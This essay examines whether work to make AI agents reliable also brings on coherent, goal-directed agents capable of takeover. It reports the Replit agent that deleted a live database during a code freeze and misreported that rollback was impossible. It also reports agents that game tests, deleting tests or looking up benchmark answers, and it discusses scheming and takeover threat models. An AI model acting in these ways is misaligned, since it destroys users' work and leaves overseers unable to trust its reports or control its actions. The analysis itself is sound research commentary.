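# Does making AI agents more reliable bring dangerous, goal-directed agents sooner?

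## The worry, and what a reliable agent is

An AI agent is an AI model that a program runs in a loop with tools, so that it can take many actions toward one task. The model reads the task, picks an action such as searching the web, editing a file or querying a database, reads the result and picks the next action. A large job can take hundreds of these steps. Agents now write software and handle customers' requests, but they often fail in ways that a competent person would not. They lose track of long tasks, contradict themselves from one run to the next, or take destructive steps that nobody asked for. These erratic failures serve no goal, and they often disappear when someone reruns the task.

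Developers, customers and safety researchers all want fewer such failures. Some people who study the risks of advanced AI worry that this apparent safety work might also lead sooner to AI systems that are able to take power from people, because an agent that no longer fails in these ways can carry out a long harmful plan as well as a long useful one.

### A deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, was building an application with an agent from the company Replit. Lemkin described in plain language what the application should do and the agent wrote the code, which programmers call vibe coding. After nine days the agent deleted the application's live database, which contained real data. According to SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, the database held 1,206 records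 of executives and about as many company profiles. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent was to change nothing, and had warned it eleven times in capital letters.

The agent's messages afterwards made matters worse. Fortune (2025) quotes one that called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part", and the agent said it had panicked when database queries came back empty. Such an explanation is just more generated text, and weak evidence of what went wrong. The agent also falsely told Lemkin that no rollback could restore the database. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) recounts from Lemkin's posts that he tried the rollback and it worked. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* notes that Replit's own quick-start guide described a rollback that covers database changes. Lemkin called the false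 statement a lie. But SaaStr also lists the agent's lack of access to Replit's internal backup documentation as one of the things that went wrong, so the agent could have made the same statement out of ignorance.

The deletion fits the description of an erratic failure fairly well, since nobody has named a goal that it served. The agent's violations of the code freeze fit less well, because they kept happening. On 20 July, the agent changed the code again seconds after Lemkin posted that there was no way to enforce a freeze on such a platform.

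Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced fixes within days. The main fix separates the database the agent works on from the one customers use. Replit's documentation page *Production Databases* explains that once an application is published, changes made in development no longer directly modify its live data. Replit also improved the rollback, gave the agent access to the documentation about it, and began building a planning mode that lets users discuss a project without the agent changing anything.

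The separation and the planning mode limit what the agent can reach, and the better rollback makes damage easier to undo. The separation doesn't make the agent better at respecting a freeze, and SaaStr doubted that the planning mode would truly enforce one. Developers could also prevent the same accident by improving the agent. They could train it to keep following an instruction over a hundred hours of work, check what a command will do before running it, investigate an empty query result, and report accurately what it has done. This would also have saved the database, but it would have made the agent better at every other long job, including jobs that no one should want done. The worry concerns this second kind of repair, because restricting an agent's access doesn't make it more capable.

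### The worry in five premises

An agent is misaligned when it pursues something its developers or users did not intend. A coding agent that deletes tests whenever doing so raises its score is misaligned, whereas one that deletes a test because it misread a file name has made a mistake. Mild cases of misalignment are already common. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AIs that cheat on a task and then often fail to mention it, even to a user who would obviously want to know.

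Takeover means AI systems gaining power over people that people cannot take back. In Cold Takes' *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, a company trains an AI named Alex to be competent at a wide variety of tasks and to behave in ways that look safe to human evaluators. Alex becomes a capable, creative planner and, by the end of the story, seeks to overthrow humans in an uprising or coup. The essay uses the story to show how training that rewards competence and good appearances could end badly, though it concedes that events are very unlikely to follow this exact course.

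The worry about reliability came up in a debate among safety researchers over Abram Demski's *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (2025). *Anti-Slop Interventions?* proposed that people concerned with AI risk should help make AI models more coherent and less prone to "slop", output that looks right but is wrong. Demski was most concerned about slop that might persuade a laboratory that it had found a way to make superintelligent AI safe when it had not. A commenter asked what would stop people from using the improved models to speed up capabilities research as much as safety research, which would leave the world less time to react. A reply defending the proposal accepted that the work would probably accelerate capabilities but held that it could still be worth doing.

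That exchange was mostly about AI as a research assistant. Applied to agents in general, the worry comes to five premises.

1. Reliability work raises an agent's ability to finish long plans of any kind. Checking a step before building on it, trying again after a tool fails and remembering what is already done are useful whatever the plan is for. Seth Herd, in *Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop* (2026), expects as much of the skill of knowing when to double-check one's own reasoning. Language models with more of it would make fewer errors, and Herd adds that they would also be more capable in general and would hasten the arrival of AI that improves itself.

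2. Reliability work makes agents more coherent in pursuit of goals. Goal-directed AI, as Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes it, consistently does whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. An agent that wanders off or undoes its own work does not meet that description. Take the wandering away, the premise runs, and a goal-directed agent is what remains. (Coherence can mean anything from sticking to one task to serving a single aim across many tasks, and the premise needs the more demanding sense if it is to lead to takeover.)

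3. Unreliability is part of what now prevents takeover. Seizing power would be a long project. An agent, or many copies of one, would have to gain access and resources step by step, keep this from the people who check on it, and carry on after setbacks. Agents that lose the thread of a coding job would presumably lose the thread of a conspiracy, in which case their erratic failures protect people by accident.

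4. The goals agents pursue do not improve at the same pace. A developer can see that an agent has failed a task, and can train against the failure. What an agent is aiming at when it succeeds is much harder to see. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe* (2024) argues that AIs able to do novel science will need abilities which, given how imprecisely training shapes behaviour, lead to misaligned pursuit of goals. The same report grants that the systems of 2024 did not seem dangerously capable or goal-directed.

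5. Safety-motivated reliability work changes the timing. Companies that sell agents already have every commercial reason to make them dependable. According to this premise, what safety researchers add on top moves the arrival of dangerous agents by enough to matter.

The conclusion depends on all of them. If agents could finish long plans but had no lasting aims, the danger would come from the people who give them orders, which is a serious but different problem. If something other than clumsiness prevents a takeover, such as locked-down computers or attentive staff, then making agents less clumsy removes little protection. If agents' goals improved as fast as their execution, they would be reliable servants. And if the companies would have made the same agents equally reliable by the same date, a safety researcher who joined in has not changed when those agents arrive.

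The opposing view is that reliable agents are easier to predict and oversee, because their behavior in testing is a good guide to what they will do at work. On this view, reliability is a large part of what makes AI safe. This is consistent with the idea in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that AI is a tool people can and should stay in control of.

### Four dimensions of reliability

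In everyday speech, a reliable agent is one that usually gets things right. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a Princeton University group, gives a more precise definition, drawing on fields where failure kills people, such as aviation, nuclear power and car manufacturing. Engineers in those fields want a system to behave the same way each time, cope with bad conditions, give warning when it can't handle a situation, and do limited damage when it fails. They do not certify it on its average performance. The paper turns these demands into four dimensions, measured by twelve metrics in total, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

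The first is consistency, which is how similarly an agent behaves when someone runs the same task again under the same conditions. The agent may succeed on one run and fail on the next. It may also succeed both times by different routes, which makes its work harder to audit, or use fifty times as much computing on one run as on another. The metrics cover outcomes, the types of action the agent takes, their order, and the resources it uses.

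A robust agent keeps working when conditions are less than ideal. It retries when a website times out, still finds the departure time after an airline changes the date format in its database, and does the same thing whether the customer writes "cancel my subscription" or "end my plan".

In this scheme, predictability depends on the agent's stated confidence. The agent should be calibrated, meaning that it completes about 80% of the tasks on which it states 80% confidence. Calibration alone is not enough, because an agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks can be perfectly calibrated by stating 70% confidence on every one, which doesn't help its user decide which results to check. The researchers therefore also measure discrimination, the extent to which confidence is higher on the tasks the agent gets right. They combine the two in a Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between confidence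 and outcome.

The researchers define safety narrowly, as how often an agent breaks the rules of its job and how much harm follows when it does. To score it, they multiply the chance of a violation by its average severity and subtract the result from 1. They report this score separately from the overall reliability score because an average would hide the cases that matter most. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have a good average.

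Rabanser and colleagues class the Replit deletion under two of these headings. They call it a failure of safety because an irreversible deletion is about as severe as a database error gets. They also call it a possible failure of robustness because the agent's respect for a ban on deletion might have depended on the wording. They believe tests with reworded instructions could have exposed this weakness before release, but they reached that view in hindsight, from accounts of the incident rather than tests on Replit's agent.

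### How to score consistency

Of the twelve metrics, outcome consistency does most to separate reliability from success. Suppose an agent attempts each of T tasks several times, and let p be the share of attempts at a given task that succeed. Its outcome consistency is the average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²:

C = (1/T) × Σ (2p − 1)²

The expression comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p(1 − p), which has a maximum of 0.25 when p is 0.5. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the quotient from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)².

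Two agents that both succeed on 50% of their attempts can have very different consistency scores. One agent always solves the same half of the tasks and never solves the others, so its chance of success, p, is 1 on each task in the first half and 0 on each of the rest. Since (2 × 1 − 1)² and (2 × 0 − 1)² both equal 1, its average is 1, which is perfect consistency. The other agent solves every task half the time, so p is 0.5 throughout, (2 × 0.5 − 1)² = 0, and its average is 0. The two would tie on an ordinary leaderboard, but they are very different to a business, because a manager can learn which tasks to keep away from the first agent, while the second is equally likely to fail on any task.

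The score falls steeply, from 1 to 0.36 for a task with one failure in five attempts. Over five attempts, an agent with an even chance of success on each will average about 0.2 rather than 0, because five results can't split evenly and sometimes all agree. An agent that fails every task every time scores 1. Consistency can therefore rise because occasional successes become steady ones, which makes the agent stronger, or because they give way to steady failures, which makes it weaker but earns the same score.

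An early version of the paper used the wrong formula for consistency. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the researchers had used an estimate of variance that overstates the spread in pass-or-fail data, so any task whose runs did not all have the same result scored zero. The consistency figures of 30% to 75% that circulated in early 2026 come from that version, and the corrected scores are mostly higher.

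### What the measurements found

The Princeton group tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks). GAIA consists of questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning, and the group used 165 of them. In τ-bench (tau-bench), the agent works on an airline's service desk, where it talks to a simulated customer, looks things up in a database, and changes bookings or issues refunds under a written policy. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the group used only the other 26.

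Every agent attempted every task five times. Where a model allowed it, the researchers set its temperature to zero, which switches off the deliberate randomness in its choice of words, so any remaining variation came from sources such as rounding differences in the hardware. To test the agents under harder conditions, they had another model rewrite each task in five ways that kept the meaning but added the typos, abbreviations and half-sentences of a hurried user. They also renamed fields, changed date formats, and gave each tool call a one-in-five chance of a fault such as a timeout or a server error. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100, and had a language model check the transcripts for broken rules, such as a refund of the wrong amount or a skipped identity check.

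Over the roughly two years that the models span, accuracy climbed steadily but overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, which has open-ended tasks. Two of the newest models in the study, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

Some dimensions of reliability improved more than others. Calibration improved noticeably, and recent models broke far fewer rules, although incorrect charges and refunds were still their most common violation. Discrimination, the ability to tell their good answers from their bad ones, improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some recent models were worse at it. Most agents handled faults and changed formats well, but several still did worse when the task was reworded. This is odd, because a server error is a more serious disruption.

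Consistency improved little. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order, and agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every run. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a problem and so vary more in which one they use. Models that reason at length before acting were generally more reliable than those that do not, but their reliability, too, lagged behind their accuracy.

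A few rows from the tracker show how loosely the measures hang together.

| Agent | Accuracy | Overall reliability | Outcome consistency | Predictability | Share of tasks with no rule broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest overall reliability | 74.6% | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Highest accuracy | 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Lowest outcome consistency | 50.3% | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
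| Lowest accuracy | 16.7% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.67 |

The weakest agent is almost as consistent as the best ones, largely because it fails the same tasks every time. The least consistent agent succeeds about half the time, where results have the most room to vary. Predictability separates strong agents from weak ones much more clearly than consistency does.

The two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and their tasks take minutes, while Lemkin's project took days. The researchers used one scaffold (the program that connects a model to its tools) per benchmark, and another might have given different results. The language model that judged rule-breaking can also make mistakes, and labs have released stronger models since May 2026. Still, the finding that accuracy improved faster than reliability is fairly solid for the period studied, because it held for all three companies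 and didn't change when the formula was corrected and newer models were added.

It is less clear whether the gains were small in absolute terms. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan noted in *New Paper*, a companion essay from February 2026, that a straight line through their early data would reach perfect reliability in three years, but they did not expect progress to follow that line. They expected the step from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as the one from 99% to 99.9%. They also thought that agents working alone where the stakes are high would need between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy before reliability stopped being a separate concern.

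Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton want developers to close the gap, and say openly that this should help them build better agents. They respond to the objection that reliability is redundant once models are capable enough by calling their kind of evaluation "a basis for accelerating model development", because developers have to know where and why agents fail in order to build more capable ones. They also propose that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety that an agent must reach before it moves from a trial to real use. Agents that passed would go on to do more work without anyone approving each step. The researchers present both effects as benefits, but someone who holds the worry would see them as examples of its first and last premises.

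None of the twelve metrics measures an agent's goals, and the study leaves out deliberate attacks and the alignment of AI with human values. When the researchers audited the scaffold they used for GAIA, they found many cases in which an agent had looked up the answer on a website with a copy of the benchmark. An agent that did this successfully on every run would have earned full marks for outcome consistency. The researchers have since blocked the common sites. In the paper's closing impact statement, they warn more generally that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated and still pursue goals its user did not intend.

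## What a coherent agent is

The second premise of the worry is that reliability work makes agents pursue goals more coherently. Whether it does depends on what "coherent" means, and researchers use the word for several properties that don't always occur together. The best-known experiments on coherence measured only one of these properties, which is not the one that matters most for a takeover.

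### Four senses of the word

Suppose a company has an agent that books its employees' travel. The agent's errors agree across runs if it makes the same mistake each time someone repeats a request, such as booking a flight to the same wrong airport. An agent whose errors agree can still fail constantly, because agreement describes only the pattern of the errors.

Coherence is different from making few errors over a long task, such as arranging flights, hotels and visas for a conference of forty people.

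An agent is coherent within a task if everything it does during the task serves the task's objective. For example, an agent booking a trip to a meeting searches, compares and pays in order to get the traveller there, and doesn't start unrelated work such as redesigning the expenses form. A coherent agent can still fail, for instance because it relied on an out-of-date timetable.

An agent is coherent across tasks if its actions in separate tasks and copies serve one lasting objective. For example, a booking agent would be coherent in this sense if all its copies quietly favoured the same airline, whichever employee asked. The concern about dangerous agents depends on this kind of coherence, because a takeover would require many runs and copies to work toward the same end.

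Some familiar cases show how far the four can separate.

| | Errors agree across runs | Few errors over a long task | Coherence within a task | Coherence across tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | Yes | Yes | Has only one task |
| Payroll program | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Large company | Sometimes | No | Partly | Roughly |
| Agent that does every assigned task well and aims at nothing further | Either way | Yes | Yes | No |

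A thermostat that reads two degrees too warm makes the same error every day, and everything it does is directed at keeping one temperature. It is harmless because it can only switch a boiler on and off. A payroll program may pay ten thousand people correctly every month for years, but it does nothing to make sure it will still be running the next month.

A large company's departments duplicate each other's work, and one division's discounts reduce another's sales. Yet over thirty years, thousands of employees who never meet one another keep the company profitable and fend off threats to its existence. A lasting objective can evidently survive many errors, so a clumsy agent may still have one.

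The agent in the last row is the reliable servant that people with the opposing view have in mind. Reliability scores alone are not enough to distinguish it from an agent that has a lasting objective of its own and, for now, serves that objective best by doing good work.

Economists and decision theorists also use "coherent" to describe an agent's preferences. Preferences are complete if the agent can rank any two outcomes, and transitive if they never form a circle, such as preferring tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea. Someone with circular preferences might pay a little for each swap and end up with the original drink and less money. When preferences are consistent enough, a utility function (a single number for each outcome) can represent them. But an agent could rank every outcome consistently and never act to bring any of them about.

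### Using one's abilities for a goal

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured something close to coherence within a task. They define goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use the resources and abilities it has for the goal it has been given. Success alone is a poor sign of this, since a weak model can do its utmost and fail while a strong one succeeds with half an effort. The researchers therefore compare a model's score with the score it would get by using its abilities fully:

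GD = (actual score − score from random actions) / (score from full use of abilities − score from random actions)

Say the task is to build a tall tower. If random stacking averages 15 cm, full use of the model's abilities would give 17 cm, and the model builds 16.5 cm, then GD is 1.5/2, or 0.75. A model can score 1 on a task it does badly if it does as well as it can.

The test took place in a simulated world of three to five blocks. A model could measure a block's height, but the readings had a typical random error of 10%, so measuring more than once gave a better estimate. One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, and another was to sort all the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In a harder version, the model also had to build the towers, while one action in five was replaced by a random one and one status update in five included an irrelevant passage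 from Wikipedia. The researchers measured each model's ability on separate steps, such as estimating the height of a single block. They then simulated how the whole task would go if the model did every step as well as it had in the separate tests.

Most of the eight models, all from early 2025 or before, fell short of full goal-directedness. All eight took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each only once and built a poor pair of towers. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified tower but did no better than the others when it also had to plan the towers. The models ranked similarly across tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable trait. Telling a model to "really go for it" reduced the shortfall but did not eliminate it.

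Reliability work tries to remove this slackness. An agent that takes a second reading before it builds is more reliable and, by this definition, more goal-directed. Everitt and colleagues note that developers could increase the risk by training models to score well on the measure, but think developers already have plenty of other reasons to make models more goal-directed.

However, the experiments cover only the goal given in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues say they did not assess goals a model may have picked up in training. A capable agent with no aims of its own could score 1 on every task.

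Judging goals from behavior has another weakness, because an agent that keeps failing may lack the ability rather than the goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore also examines the model's internal activity, using simple classifiers called probes. The researchers use the probes to recover what the agent has registered about its surroundings and the steps it plans to take, then check whether its actions fit both. Such methods might one day help detect a lasting objective, but here too the researchers chose the goals.

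### The hot mess theory

Many arguments for takeover risk involve an AI that is both extremely capable and single-minded. In the essay *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) questioned this combination, proposing that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. People seem to be the most intelligent creatures on the planet, yet they pursue conflicting goals, change them and sabotage themselves. Language models that misbehave are almost never pursuing a clear rival goal.

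Sohl-Dickstein tested the idea by surveying 14 volunteers with research experience in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Some of them drew up lists of AI models, living things, well-known people and institutions, with 60 entries in all. Five raters then ranked the entries by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. None of the raters knew the hypothesis. Within every category, the raters judged the smarter entries to be less coherent.

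The raters largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, and the wording of the question may explain why. It asked how well a single fixed utility function explains the entity's behavior, how far that behavior fits a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. A thermostat does well on the first two only because it is simple. A person with a job, a family and a passion for sailing does worse, even if the three don't conflict. Sohl-Dickstein acknowledged that people may just find it harder to see the aims of cleverer creatures, and that a smarter entity might be less coherent and still more effective. The essay calls the survey a pilot, which is about right. It adds that if intelligence and coherence began to rise together, there would be more reason to fear AI that competently pursues the wrong goal.

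### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Three years later, Sohl-Dickstein and others used measurements instead of opinions in *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026). They tested whether AI models fail the same way every time, as a system pursuing the wrong goal would, or differently each time. The paper came out of a fellowship program at the AI company Anthropic and appeared at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference.

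The researchers gave a model the same task many times and split its error in two:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average output and the right answer. Variance is the spread of the individual outputs around that average. Statisticians usually estimate the two by training a model over and over. Here the model stayed fixed, and the variation came from the random choice of words in its answers and, on the multiple-choice benchmarks, from different worked examples in the prompt. The measure of interest is the share of the error that is variance:

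error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

The researchers added up the variance over a set of questions and divided it by the total error. The result is 0 if every error repeats exactly and 1 if the outputs scatter around the right answer with no consistent bias. Of the four senses of coherence, this measures the agreement of errors across runs. The survey question asked about something much closer to a lasting objective, so the paper's experiments do not really test the essay's hypothesis.

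The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, and ran further checks on Gemma 3 and Llama 3. The models answered multiple-choice questions from GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU (general knowledge), as well as questions related to AI safety, such as how they would respond to being disconnected. They also repaired real software bugs in SWE-bench, where automatic tests decide whether a repair works. The researchers collected at least 30 samples per question. On GPQA and MMLU, they asked the leading models for a probability on each option, so that an uncertain model could divide its probability among several options instead of guessing one.

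### What the experiments found

The clearest result is that error-incoherence rose the longer a model reasoned about a question, or the more actions it took on a coding task. This held for every model and type of task. On the longer questions and tasks, the errors came mostly from variance.

Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain this. The researchers therefore compared attempts at the same question, splitting them at the model's median length for that question. Accuracy was about the same in both groups, but the longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence. This is better evidence, though it doesn't show that long reasoning causes the incoherence. On many questions, a short argument can make only one or two of the answers look plausible, while a long one can make a case for any of them, whoever does the reasoning.

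The results on model size are mixed. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions. On the hardest questions it stayed level or rose with size, but the trend is noisy. In Gemma 3, it rose slightly with size on the hardest of five groups of questions and fell on the other four. According to the paper's abstract, larger models were more incoherent "in several settings", and two of the three comparisons in its main figure on size show this. But those two are the old survey and an experiment with tiny models on an artificial task. For language models answering real questions, size seems to have reduced error-incoherence more often than it raised it.

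The artificial task tests whether a model learns what to aim at before it learns to aim consistently. The researchers wrote a simple program that finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function by taking small steps downhill. They recorded 20,000 of its runs and trained models of about 47,000 to 5 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to predict each next step. Then they had the models take 2,048 steps on their own from thousands of starting points. Larger models ended up closer to the bottom, and their bias shrank much faster than their variance, meaning that they learned where the bottom was sooner than they learned to get there reliably.

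If the same held for agents doing real work, it would be reassuring, because they would be more likely to pursue the right goal badly than the wrong one well. But the target here was a single exact point that was clear from the training data, and developers can seldom specify what they want from an agent that well.

The last experiment tested ensembling, or combining several attempts. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to every GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As expected from theory, averaging E answers divided the variance by E and did not change the bias. Allowing models to reason for longer also reduced error-incoherence slightly in most cases. An agent can seldom average its actions, since an action like deleting a database can't be repeated, but the researchers expect other kinds of error correction to have a similar effect.

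This matters for reliability work, much of which reduces variance. Suppose a company's agent predicts how many hours deliveries will take. Its predictions are 0.2 hours too long on average, so its squared bias is 0.04. They also vary around their average with a standard deviation of 0.4 hours, so the variance is 0.16. The total error is 0.20, and 80% of it is variance. The company then has the agent make eight independent predictions for each delivery and uses their average.

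| | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prediction | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 80% |
| Average of eight | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 33% |

Two thirds of the remaining error is now systematic, up from one fifth, but the predictions still run 12 minutes too long, exactly as they did before. The systematic share rose because the other error shrank, so the increase doesn't mean that reliability work turned an erratic agent into one that steadily pursues the wrong thing.

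### Objections and replies

Soon after the paper came out, the essay *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objected that error-incoherence is a ratio, so it doesn't measure how often or how badly a system fails. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would rarely make errors, yet it would count as almost perfectly incoherent. The measure would also rate a broken model as perfectly coherent if it gave the same answer to every question.

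The formula the researchers used for coding tasks shows this. If an agent passes a given test in a fraction p of its runs, its error is 1 − p, its squared bias is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p). Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error, so on a single pass-or-fail test it equals the success rate, p. If p rises from 0.6 to 0.9, error-incoherence does too, and the agent counts as more incoherent. Yet it also counts as more consistent by the Princeton group's measure, outcome consistency, which rises from 0.04 to 0.64.

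This also means that error-incoherence doesn't have to rise on harder tasks just because models make more mistakes there. On a single test, a lower success rate lowers the ratio. Over many tests, the ratio can rise or fall, depending on whether the failures are concentrated on tests that the agent never passes.

In a reply beneath the critical essay, the researchers conceded that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what they studied, and that calling it coherence had caused a lot of confusion. They changed the term to "error-incoherence" in the paper and revised the blog post about it. But they maintained that the measure is interesting, arguing that when a system's few errors are nearly all variance, any wrong goal it pursues in one run will not be the goal it pursues in the next. That is a fair reply if the danger would require many copies to act together,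 but it is less reassuring if a single bad run could do the damage.

The critical essay also points out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are putting great effort into systems that can solve very hard problems over long periods, and calls it strange to forecast incoherence for an industry that is trying to build the opposite. The researchers' side replied that the laboratories work to reduce total error and put no meaningful pressure on how that error divides into bias and variance. The paper is about what the remaining failures look like, and models can get much better overall while those failures stay erratic. Both sides can be right because they mean different things by coherence. The critics mean that agents will make few errors over long tasks, and the paper doesn't contradict that.

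Hägele and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that a language model is naturally a system that moves from state to state, not an optimizer, which steers toward a fixed target. Only a vanishingly small fraction of all possible state-to-state systems are optimizers. Critics replied that systems that produce grammatical English are also vanishingly rare, yet training finds them without trouble. The researchers agreed, and said their point was that developers have to work for every such property and nobody should assume that optimizing comes more easily than the rest. This argument doesn't settle which properties training produces first, so it supports neither side.

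Schemers, AIs that behave well during tests in order to gain power later, are a harder problem. According to the critical essay, the paper more or less rules them out by assumption. The researchers replied that a schemer fits their framework because it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody intended, which is bias. That is true of its eventual behavior, but a schemer that behaved perfectly in every test would show no bias there, and any errors a schemer did make in tests could be genuine mistakes with high variance. Low measured bias is therefore weak evidence that an agent has no hidden objective.

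Finally, the measure lumps together failures with different causes. An agent may read an instruction, such as Lemkin's code freeze, and lose track of it after thousands of words of later work. It may never look for a fact that would have stopped it, such as whether a database is live. Or it may have all the facts but weigh two of its rules wrongly. Researchers could separate these cases by repeating the instruction just before the risky step, or prompting the agent to ask for more information first, and seeing which failures disappear. The first two kinds of failure are ordinary targets for reliability work. The third could reflect what the agent has learned to value, and better memory wouldn't fix it.

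In the revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues treat their results as some evidence that when future AIs fail, the failures may resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained the AI to pursue. They give the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant, gets distracted reading French poetry and lets the plant melt down. The comparison to accidents is a reasonable summary of how models from the summer of 2025 failed. Laboratories have since released far stronger models, and the mixed results on model size are little help in predicting how those fail.

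### When the training objective is wrong

The researchers divide bias into two gaps. The first is between what a model does on average and what its training rewarded, and the second is between what the training rewarded and what the developers wanted. They worry most about the second, which their experiments left out. They believe it was close to zero in the tasks they chose, which had correct answers and automatic tests.

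In practice it often isn't. Suppose 0.1 hours of the delivery agent's 0.2-hour overshoot comes from training that penalized late deliveries more than early ones, so that padded predictions scored well. The other 0.1 comes from the agent not yet having learned its training objective properly. Better training can remove the second part, and averaging can remove nearly all the variance. The total error then falls from 0.20 to about 0.01, and what remains comes from the badly chosen objective.

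Hägele and colleagues expect the same of AI in general. As models improve, variance and imperfect learning should both shrink toward zero, leaving any mistake in the training objective as the main source of error. They conclude that research on badly specified goals and on reward hacking (earning a high score by means the developers did not intend) becomes relatively more important. The coding agent that deletes tests to raise its score is an early example. Reliability work would not stop it from deleting tests, and could make it do so more consistently.

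This part of the paper supports the worry most. Even so, an agent that reliably games the scoring of each task is coherent only within each task. It might delete the tests in one project without having any goal that extends to the next.

### From finishing tasks to lasting aims

Premise 2 is clearly true in two senses. Reliability work aims to make agents commit fewer errors over long tasks, and an agent that stops drifting, or takes the second measurement the job requires, is more coherent within a task. Whether it also becomes more coherent across tasks depends on what else it learns in training.

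The best reason to expect this comes from the length of the work. Developers train a model on episodes, stretches of activity after which it receives a score. In the report *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith argues that training models to pursue long-term goals makes them more likely to end up with goals that reach beyond the episode. He notes that developers could do this with long episodes, or with short ones designed to produce a model that plans much further ahead. An agent that has to finish a month-long project despite outages, staff changes and lost notes needs something to keep it on course, and a general concern for the outcome would do that. There is no obvious reason for that concern to end when the training episode does.

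However, the training score can depend only on what happens during the episode, whether that lasts five minutes or a month. A model that sacrificed part of its score for a result next year would do worse than one that didn't, and training would push it away from such sacrifices. The only exception is a model that played along with training for the sake of its later aims. Training for reliability therefore gives an agent strong reason to finish its current task, but no direct reason to care about later ones.

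Good performance alone can't show what motivates an agent. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* points out that nearly identical behavior in training can come from different motives and lead to radically different results once the model is in use. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) describes three families of motives that would each lead a model to perform as well as possible in training. The model might seek whatever gets it selected for use, pursue a further goal that being in use would let it achieve, or have a patchwork of narrower motives that happens to produce the same behavior. An agent that does its assigned work and aims at nothing further could belong to the last family.

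Experiments on preferences come closest to testing whether anything in a model persists from one task to the next. *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mazeika and colleagues, asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes and found that larger models chose more decisively and fitted a utility function better. The chance of a circular preference among three outcomes fell below 1% in the largest. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) tested models on series of statements that vary by degree, where a model with coherent values should favour each statement more strongly than the one before. By that standard, current models are less coherent than the earlier work suggested, and whether a model reasons before choosing matters more than its size.

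Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, didn't just ask 20 models for their opinions but made them start on the tasks they chose. The models tended to pick the shorter version of a dull task, such as sorting a list, more often than the shorter version of a creative one. They avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. More capable models had stronger preferences and fewer circular ones, and many of the preferences had no obvious source in training. This increase in coherence with capability is roughly the trend that Sohl-Dickstein named as a warning sign, though in the economists' sense of coherence. The study is also the best evidence here for lasting dispositions, because the preferences appeared in separate conversations and were often similar across different companies' models. But preferring one available task to another is very different from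 working to bring about an outcome.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested that further step. They first ranked seven models' preferences among outcomes such as saving lives in different countries or adopting various policies. The rankings predicted about 94% of choices not used to fit them. Then they had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition, in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Judges who could not see the promised outcome compared the entries. Entries written for an outcome the model ranked high beat entries written for one it ranked low 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance.

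The experiment could detect differences in effort. When the prompt stressed how much the competition mattered, the resulting work won 76.8% of comparisons. When winning would fund something generally harmful, quality fell below that of entries with no sponsor. So the promised outcome could affect a model's work, but the seven models, despite having consistent preferences, made no extra effort for the outcomes they ranked higher. The tasks were short pieces of writing and the models were not the strongest available, so a lasting objective could still show up in longer work or in better models.

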